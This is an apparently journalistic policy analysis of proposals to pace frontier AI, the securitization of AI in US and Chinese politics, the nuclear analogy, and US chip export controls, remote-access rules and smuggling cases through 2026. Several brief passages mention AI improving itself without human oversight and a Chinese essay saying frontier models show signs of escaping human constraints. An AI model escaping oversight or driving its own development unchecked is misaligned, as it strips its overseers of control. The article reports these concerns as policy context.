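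On November 30, in OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The post also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and says that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems.

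OpenAI favours perplexity as a measure of progress. Perplexity shows how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that each company promise not to pass shared limits, based on loss and other measurements, until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough.

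Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, because he wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. He considers loss a good research tool, partly because it helps predict how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. But loss doesn't measure what a model learns in the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for results such as working code or correct answers to science problems. A company could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable by doing more reinforcement learning.

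This problem would be worse between states. OpenAI and Anthropic can publish their figures and test some of each other's claims on the models they have released to the public. But loss is measured on the raw model, before reinforcement learning, and a company may never release that version. A foreign government would need access to it or would have to trust the developer's word. A limit on compute would track ability less closely, but outsiders can at least look for the chips.

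Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also moved towards limits. In 2024, he called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He followed in November with principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. These include risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own development, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei would support a complete pause only if it included a freeze in China that others could verify, according to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*.

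Others think the United States could begin alone. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from. How much the American lead shrank would depend on how much Chinese companies rely on those models. If half of China's progress came from copying, a six-month American delay would slow China by about three months and shorten the lead by the other three. If Chinese companies relied mostly on their own research, the lead would shrink by nearly the whole six months.

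## How governments came to treat AI as a security question

People who propose slowing AI development have to win over governments that already see it as a contest with a rival. Those governments adopted this view in less than ten years, without proof that the contest threatens anyone's survival.

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde explained how an issue can become a security question, a process they called securitization. In their theory, someone with authority, such as a president or a defence minister, says that something valuable, often the state itself, could be destroyed unless the country acts at once. An audience, such as a legislature or the public, then accepts or rejects the claim. If the audience accepts it, the speaker has more freedom to take measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such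 as secrecy, emergency spending or bypassing normal procedures.

Under the theory, an issue can be securitized even if the threat is not real. In 2002, President George W. Bush told Americans that Iraq's weapons of mass destruction endangered them, and Congress authorised war. Inspectors later found no stockpiles, but the securitization had succeeded because Congress accepted the claim. Calling AI "securitized" therefore doesn't settle whether it threatens a state's survival.

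### How American institutions talk about AI

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) applied securitization theory to the United States. They selected 25 "speech acts", meaning texts by people or institutions with the authority to influence debate. These came from government bodies, scientific and technical organisations, and the press, mainly CNN and The New York Times. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "threat", "regulation" and "adversary", then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

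People can talk about security in terms of threats or risks. Those who use threat language name an enemy and call for urgent, exceptional action. Those who use risk language describe harm that could come from many causes and call for precautions such as testing and monitoring.

The language of risk and the language of threat came with different policies. Passages about regulation also carried the "risk" code 66 times but the "threat" code only 7 times. Risk was about three times as common as threat overall, which explains only part of that ninefold difference. "Adversary" appeared 18 times with "militarization" and once with "regulation".

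Government bodies also differed from each other. In President Joe Biden's 2023 order on safe AI, regulation made up 20 percent of all codings and militarization less than 2 percent. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise it and the president, militarization made up almost 11 percent and regulation about 3 percent. That report, which the study lists as the commission's 2019 interim report, mentioned China 696 times. Two of the 25 texts, including a 2024 speech by Secretary of State Antony Blinken on AI and sustainable development, did not treat AI as a security issue.

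Scientists and technical experts more often described AI as a danger to all of humanity, a framing that securitization theory calls macrosecuritization. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction is an example. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is an exception because it presents the danger as one to the "free world".

| How people talk about AI | What they say is in danger | What they ask for | Example |
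|---|---|---|---|
| National threat | The state or its allies | Military strength, exceptional powers | National Security Commission on AI |
| Threat to humanity | Everyone | Urgent action by all governments | Center for AI Safety's statement |
| Risk | Something a government can protect through good management | Precautions, monitoring | Biden's 2023 order |
| Ordinary politics | Nothing in particular | A balance of costs and benefits | Blinken's 2024 speech |

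Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give several likely reasons why governments describe AI as a threat or as a risk. Rivalry with China encourages threat language, as does the involvement of defence institutions, whose job is to prepare for enemies. Civilian agencies already have regulatory tools, so they tend to describe AI as a risk they can manage. The president's politics may also matter, since most of the threat language came from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk language from Biden's. The researchers consider this inconclusive because some of Trump's orders from that term used language much like Biden's.

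Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect the consequences of treating AI as a security question to depend on what governments fear most. If Washington makes AI companies guard their model weights against Chinese spies, the weights also become harder for terrorists to steal, which benefits other countries. If governments mainly fear each other, they are more likely to militarize AI, neglect safety or even attack a rival's data centres. Describing AI as a threat can also make the public more willing to accept extreme policies such as mass surveillance. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would rather handle most AI risks through ordinary regulation. They point out that Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report their training and test results, much as aircraft and drug makers must, and that such rules can be justified without claiming that national survival is at stake.

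Counting words cannot show whether an argument caused a policy, because it does not reveal whether the audience believed the argument or whether the government would have acted the same way without it. The researchers also chose the 25 texts themselves, and a legal order will contain many passages about regulation whatever its drafters fear. Biden's order is the study's main example of the milder risk language, yet a year earlier his administration had imposed sweeping controls on chip sales to China. To find out what persuaded officials, researchers would need interviews, internal papers or a comparison with countries where nobody made the argument.

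### From a Chinese plan to containment

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, traces American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2019, US Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the armed forces. The Department of Defense requested about $800 million for AI in 2021 and $1.8 billion in 2024.

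The National Security Commission on AI published its final report in 2021. Eric Schmidt, who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, chaired the commission, and many of its members came from the technology industry. The commission warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans." It recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking machines.

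In a speech in September 2022, Jake Sullivan, the Biden administration's national security adviser, said that being a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". The controls on chips and chipmaking equipment followed in October.

Some of the people who had argued for this policy then helped to carry it out. Jason Matheny, for example, served on the commission and then worked on technology policy at the White House. Securitization theory describes a speaker who persuades an audience, but here some of the speakers were also in the audience, which makes it difficult to say when, or whether, anyone was persuaded.

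Fear of AGI only partly explains the turn to containment. When the Commerce Department announced the October 2022 export controls, it said China was using advanced chips to develop weapons and monitor its own citizens. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, and Transformer reports that senior officials then became much more concerned about AGI. The idea that the first country to build AGI would gain lasting dominance gave them a stronger reason to continue the policy.

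The second Trump administration kept the language of a race but drew different conclusions from it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined victory as getting the world to use American technology instead of China's. He therefore preferred that China run its AI systems on American chips rather than learn to make its own. Biden's officials had used the same rivalry to justify keeping such chips out of China.

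National security also became an argument against regulation. In December 2025, Trump signed an order intended to stop American states from passing their own AI laws. Its opening sentence links US leadership in AI to national security and to "dominance across many domains" (Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). The federal government claimed power over the states, which fits the usual expectation from securitization theory that governments gain power in an emergency, but it used that power to free companies from rules.

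Audiences do not always accept such arguments. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although supporters of the ban had argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China. Trump's order, issued five months later, did not need a vote.

### "Super intelligence" and its task force

By September 2026, company employees and executives were calling for a slowdown. Trump responded by praising the technology and promising to watch over it. Graham (2026) reported in *Trump floats ‘AI Force’ to boost industry* that he suggested an "AI Force" that would help AI grow but also look for "BAD". He then told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Stanciuc reports that Trump asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and that 65 percent of more than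 50,000 votes went to the first.

The White House's September 29 order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's official term for AI. Federal agencies must use it in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but existing rules, contracts and grants can keep the old term. Politico described the change as an attempt to rebrand AI "amid calls to rein in its development", according to Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

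Technology executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia came to the White House the same day and joined Trump in signing a voluntary commitment to police themselves. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

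On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to keep America in the lead. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The four report to Trump and his chief of staff (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The wider group includes the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and Sacks. The force has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Trump did not say what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

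These events fit the theory only partly. Trump presented AI as a great opportunity, bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and did not ask for emergency powers. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that governments can also securitize an issue through what they do, without speaking of survival. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Clayton, who runs the US intelligence agencies, now also leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. An intelligence chief is likely to look at AI differently from a commerce or labour secretary. On the other hand, Trump told the group to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, which is how governments handle ordinary policy.

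The Pentagon's AI office changed its name too, and has since become less open. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts urged the office to give the public more information, as it used to. Securitization theory predicts exceptional measures such as secrecy, but the new name and a redesigned website could also explain some of the missing information.

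Other documents from 2026 use more moderate language. Trump's June order on advanced AI, for instance, required agencies to protect government computers from AI-enabled attacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. In the discourse study's terms, this combines rivalry with risk management.

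### Is China racing for the same thing?

China's government has its own way of describing AI as a security question. Its 2017 AI plan called the technology a new focus of international competition and linked it to national security. Chinese military planners have long expected "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI helps command forces and operate weapons. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), the political scientist Jinghan Zeng argued that the central government used security language to get local officials, companies, researchers and the public to support its goals. He also linked this language to the Communist Party's concern for its own hold on power, which is separate from the country's independence.

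A country can compete in AI without racing to build a superintelligence. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on using AI across industries to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. According to Transformer, it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan that China released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to steam engines, electricity and the internet, none of which gave one country lasting control over the others.

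Chinese researchers also disagree about how to reach AGI. Many American companies expect to get there by training language models with ever more compute. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, thinks AGI will need a body that can interact with the physical world. China has fewer advanced chips, so it would make little sense for its companies to rely on compute alone.

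Public plans are weak evidence against a secret project, because a government would leave it out of them. Stronger evidence is that China has not brought its computing power under central control, which a serious state effort to build AGI would require, according to Transformer. The article also compares the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese company Zhipu AI had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. This comparison is less convincing, because in 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba promised to spend more than $50 billion on cloud computing and AI over three years.

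China's abilities may also matter more to Washington than its goals. Chinese models are now close behind American ones, and a company that trains models to run factories may learn much of what it would need to build AGI. An American planner could accept that China is not racing to build AGI today and still worry about how quickly it could start.

In November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay titled "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?". It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a LessWrong post, quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay could support an agreement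 to limit AI because it describes a danger to all of humanity.

The essay discussing an intelligence explosion in the Chinese Communist Party's own journal could also support an AI race. Katzke and Futerman saw less risk of war if China did not understand what superintelligence would mean, and the essay makes that lack of understanding harder to assume. But a single essay does not set policy, and the party could use its warning to ask for cooperation, justify tighter control of Chinese companies or start a programme of its own.

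American talk of an AI race can affect the debate over safety rules in China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens with the claim that the United States is racing for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. This is one person's account, but it illustrates how describing AI development as a race might help to make it one.

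### Who gains from the idea of a race

AI companies have used the rivalry with China to ask for many different things. In one example from Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on facial recognition could let Chinese companies get ahead. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, also argued in *Artificial Power* (2025) that talk of an arms race helps companies win public money and avoid regulation.

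Some companies wanted military contracts. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, which sells data and AI systems to armed forces, said either America or its adversaries would "own AI". Scale AI won a $249 million contract with the Department of Defense in 2022, and Palantir has won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

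Some in the technology industry cited competition with China to argue for less regulation. In 2024, California legislators proposed SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. According to a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 advice to the Trump administration, citing the rivalry to support faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data.

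There is strong evidence that companies made these arguments, but weaker evidence that the arguments worked. Palantir might have won its contracts because its software was good. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but his main stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest models, whether or not people used them for anything risky. Samm Sacks calls it an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", but the Senate's 99 to 1 vote shows this does not always work.

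The companies' interests also conflict. Anthropic's chief executive has called for tighter controls on chip exports, which would make it harder for Chinese rivals to train competing models. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology. Both companies say their policy would help the United States stay ahead. Nvidia lost business because of the October 2022 controls, so they are hard to explain simply as a favour to industry.

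Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organisations whose staff and ideas shaped Biden's policy. It also paid for a programme that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Transformer discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is its main funder. People who believed AI was dangerous may have done as much to make it a security question as people who wanted to sell it.

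A claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it, but the profit makes the claim weaker evidence. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30 percent chance that China is racing to build AGI. Suppose also that a company seeking a subsidy has a 95 percent chance of saying that China is racing if it is true, and a 90 percent chance if it is not. Hearing the company say it should raise the official's estimate only to about 31 percent.

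Officials should look for evidence that does not depend on the speaker's word. In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. The New Yorker reported that one official later concluded the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". The same test applies to people who deny there is a race. Nvidia would profit from looser export rules, and AI safety groups find it easier to argue for a slowdown if China is not racing.

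### What the nuclear comparison gets right and wrong

People who want to build AI faster and people who want to stop it both compare it to nuclear weapons. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress recommended an AI programme like the Manhattan Project, the American effort that built the first atomic bombs. Supporters of international control suggest an inspection agency like the one that monitors nuclear energy. Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, writes that this comparison has won out over at least fifty others, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials.

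Gibbons finds the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons useful for showing how much power a few people have. An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. Polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with this, and members of Congress have proposed limiting a president's power to use nuclear weapons first. Some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. The heads of AI companies also make decisions that could eventually harm millions of people, such as whether to release a powerful model.

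Nuclear missiles, however, can kill huge numbers of people within half an hour of a launch order, whereas a released model does harm later, when people use it to attack a power grid or design a biological weapon, for example. A government therefore has more chances to prevent harm from AI. Governments also keep their warheads locked away and hope never to use them, while companies release models to the public and want as many people as possible to use them every day. Gibbons concludes that the US government needs to create time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

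*Today's AI Threat*, an article from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, warns that treating AI like a nuclear attack could repeat the "all-or-nothing thinking" behind some of the arms race's most dangerous moments. It suggests comparing AI instead to nuclear winter, the global cooling and crop failures that could follow a nuclear war. A policymaker who expects a single decisive moment will want to get there first, while one who expects damage to build up through many separate failures has more reason to invest in regulators, backups and emergency services.

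Nuclear history also shows how experts can gain from the dangers they warn about. In *Strange Stability*, Matias (2026) reviews the historian Benjamin Wilson's book of the same name, which describes Cold War experts who advised the government and campaigned publicly for arms control while working privately for weapons makers. Matias sees many parallels with today's debates about AI. As with AI companies, these conflicts of interest are a reason to check what the experts said, but they do not prove that the experts were wrong about the bomb.

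People who invoke the Manhattan Project disagree about its lesson. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) attributes the project's success to talented people and steady research funding, and argues that China is now better at providing both. That reasoning supports funding universities and granting visas to researchers as much as it supports building a secret laboratory.

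The Manhattan Project's beginnings resemble the AI debate more closely than its methods do. In 1939, Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt, in a letter drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Such a bomb was possible, but Germany never came close to making one. American investigators found strong evidence of this in captured papers in November 1944. The project, which by then employed more than 100,000 people, continued anyway. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left that winter because his reason for joining had gone, and no other scientist is known to have left for that reason.

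## Restricting chips and computing power

The Manhattan Project needed enriched uranium or plutonium to build an atomic bomb, and governments have since tried to limit the spread of nuclear weapons largely by controlling those materials. For AI, the United States has chosen computing power as the similar physical ingredient to control.

### Why compute is easier to control than ideas

Building a frontier model also takes data and skilled people, but chips are easier to restrict than data and research ideas, which can cross a border in seconds. Chips have to travel by ship or plane. A developer needs thousands of them in one place, with enough power to run them, and inspectors can count them. *Beyond Chips*, an analysis by the American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, adds that China already has advantages in data, manufacturing and skilled labour. Compute is therefore one of the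 few inputs that China lacks and other countries can withhold.

A few firms design the chips that provide most of the world's AI computing power. At the end of 2025, chips designed by Nvidia made up 67 percent of global AI computing capacity, Google's 18 percent and Amazon's 11 percent. China's Huawei had a small but growing share of the rest. The three American firms' combined 96 percent counts chips by designer, not owner, so it does not measure how much of the world's AI computing capacity is American-owned.

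The machines that make chips come from an equally small group of suppliers. The five largest are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. The US government can therefore withhold finished chips and, if the Dutch and Japanese governments help, the machines that make them. Since 2022, it has worked with both governments to restrict China's access to the machines.

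### How a chip control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, first decides which chips are powerful enough to need a licence. It scores them by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers the chip works on

Nvidia's H100, a chip that many companies have used to train frontier models, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set the main limit at 4,800, so the H100's TPP is more than three times the limit.

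Next, the seller has to establish where the chip is going, who owns the buyer and what the buyer will use it for. Without the ownership check, a Chinese company could get chips through a subsidiary in Malaysia. If the sale needs a licence, BIS reviews the application either case by case or with a "presumption of denial", meaning it will refuse unless the applicant has an unusually good argument. A licence may come with conditions, such as barring certain users from the machines. After delivery, officials or the seller can visit the data centre and count the chips.

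Companies can get around a control at each of these stages. They can design a chip that stays under the limit, as Nvidia did with the H20. Its TPP is about 2,400, half the limit, but it has fast memory, which helps a great deal in running a finished model and isn't measured by TPP. A buyer can order chips through a front company. A data centre operator can pass an inspection and ship the servers to China soon after.

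### From the first controls to licensed sales

The October 2022 controls covered advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and the 2023 rule tightened them. In its last days, the Biden administration went much further with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule, which also covered the weights of some AI models, would have sorted all countries into tiers with different licence requirements. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

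That left exporters unsure which requirements still applied. A year later, BIS issued guidance stating that companies based in China, or with a Chinese parent, still needed a licence to buy advanced chips anywhere in the world. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that this requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule and did not lapse with it.

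US policy on chip sales to China changed direction several times. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, then allowed them again after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that America was better off if China depended on American chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials took offense and told developers not to buy the H20. A few weeks later, China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips.

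In December 2025, the United States allowed sales to China of the H200, which matches the H100's processing speed and has better memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. Under the published conditions (Federal Register, 2026), a seller may ship China at most half as many units of a product as it sells for use in the United States. The buyer must screen remote users, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the country.

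Few of these chips seem to have arrived. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. At $34,000 per chip, the average that one large Nvidia customer in Asia paid, they would have sold for about $1.4 billion.

### The November 2026 rule

A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 chip could still rent one. In 2009, BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export, because no hardware or software was transferred, and it confirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that a data centre abroad could therefore legally sell computing time to customers who could not buy the chips.

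A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes much of this gap. It is an "interim final" rule, which means that it applies immediately and the public comments afterwards, here until January 19, 2027. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

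**Data centres with Chinese customers.** Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies based in certain countries, or to their subsidiaries. The list consists of Macau and the more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Cuba, Iran and North Korea. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot escape the requirement simply by not asking who the customers are.

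Legally, the rule still applies to the chips and not to the act of renting them out, but it continues to apply after they are delivered. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an operator who bought chips for local customers and later switches to Chinese customers also needs a licence. Data centres that already had Chinese customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence, or they risk losing access to future chips.

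"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of TPP. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which score about 15,800 each, or about 330 of its newer B200s, which score around 36,000. This is small by the standards of frontier AI. Meta reported using about 31 million chip-hours on H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, and the same work would take more than four and a half years on 760 H100s. The threshold allows ordinary business computing and small research projects, but not training a frontier model.

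A company might try to stay under the limit by renting 700 H100s at each of ten sites. The rule therefore adds together the compute of data centres that share resources and work as a unified whole, including through digital links. This should prevent a customer from splitting one large training run between sites, but it may not stop a Chinese company from renting 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites for separate tasks, such as answering users' questions.

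Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in five more countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), describes these countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter files reports. Exporters therefore need a licence to supply a Malaysian cloud company but can supply an American-owned competitor in Malaysia without one, which will not ease many governments' existing worries about dependence on Washington.

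The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made at foreign factories. It formally abolishes most of the Diffusion Rule, including its category for model weights. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

Companies can still get around the rule in some ways. It exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, because they are considered less dangerous. But a company can use the same chips to train a language model, and an outsider would struggle to notice. The rule also covers only chips that leave the United States. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that a Chinese company may still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The House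 of Representatives has passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would bring remote access under export control.

### Smuggling and diversion

Grunewald thinks smuggled and remotely rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Nobody has an official count, and the estimates vary with the method.

Nanos and colleagues look for missing chips in trade statistics. China records imports of servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan records sending to China. Taiwan lists the country to which it ships a server, while China lists the country that made it, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia is counted as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. Many of these servers may be ordinary ones that anyone can sell to China, but those that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, which is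 the price of a server full of AI chips.

Nanos and colleagues conclude from these statistics and private data that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. If each chip uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that is between 750,000 and a million chips. The public statistics support only part of this estimate. They show at least $11 billion in suspicious trade for 2026, or about 220,000 chips at $400,000 per eight-chip server. The rest depends on earlier years, other routes and data that SemiAnalysis sells to clients.

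Court cases give firmer evidence on a smaller scale. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two other men over an alleged scheme to send China about $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips. The co-founder pleaded not guilty, and another defendant signed a plea agreement in September. *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the Justice Department unsealed a new indictment on December 8 that added a Chinese electronics executive. Prosecutors allege that the co-founder had a broker use a Japanese front company to buy more than 1,000 servers for Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. Super Micro says Megaspeed has never been its customer.

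Megaspeed shows how hard it is to tell renting from smuggling. Grunewald reports that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal at the time. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 chips but not the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them in additional warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If 50,000 chips did go to China, Megaspeed would have supplied more than all the licensed H200 sales did.

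The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a company Nvidia stopped selling to in June 2025 (Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026)). The Commerce Department also had an inquiry, but halted it after Nvidia's lawyer intervened, according to a New York Times report described in Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (2026), though the order of events does not prove that the lawyer caused the halt.

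Nvidia has received subpoenas (ABC News, *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe*, 2026). Prosecutors are treating it as a witness, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said the company was "not a target of an investigation" (AsiaOne, *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes*, 2026, carrying a Reuters story). Huang resigned as chief executive in November after admitting to a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Nvidia reinstated him the same month. Huang told lawmakers that he did not believe he had shared sensitive information with her. Prosecutors have not charged her.

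In several other cases, a little-known company also ordered far more chips than it had an obvious use for. A Bangkok firm reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would need more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity. All of Thailand has only a few hundred. Before a sale, export officials could make a simple check by asking the buyer which data centres will house and power the servers.

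The table compares the ways in which a Chinese AI company can get compute.

| Source of compute | Position before November 19, 2026 | Position since then | Rough size |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200s bought under licence | Case-by-case review since January 2026 | Same | 40,000 chips (Grunewald) |
| Chips rented abroad | Generally legal | Data centre needs licensed chips above 12,000,000 TPP | Unknown |
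| Chips rented in the United States | Legal | Legal | Unknown |
| Restricted chips diverted to China | Illegal | Illegal, with licences needed in five more countries | 1.5 gigawatts or more (Nanos and colleagues) |
| Chinese chips | Legal | Legal, but foreign factories face tighter rules | At most 200,000 from Huawei in 2025 (US official estimate) |

### What the controls have done to China's AI

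The Chinese chip figure comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. BIS runs the controls, so he had a reason to present them as working, and Huawei has expanded production since. If he was roughly right, Huawei, China's leading chip designer, made only about one and a half times as many AI chips that year as one Singapore company had imported from Nvidia in three years.

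The United States is often estimated to have about ten times as much total compute as China. If that estimate counts the chips that Chinese companies smuggle and rent, and if these make up almost half of China's supply, stopping the smuggling and renting would raise the ratio to almost twenty to one. The November rule could therefore matter more than any control since 2022, if officials can enforce it.

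Export controls do not explain the whole gap in computing power between the United States and China. Phenomenal World reports that four American companies alone expected to spend $320 billion in 2025, mostly on AI infrastructure, while expected AI spending in all of China was $98 billion. Even with free trade in chips, a country that spent about a third as much would have much less compute. Many new Chinese data centres were also partly idle at the time, which is odd if chips were very scarce. The idle ones may have had older or weaker chips that nobody wanted for training.

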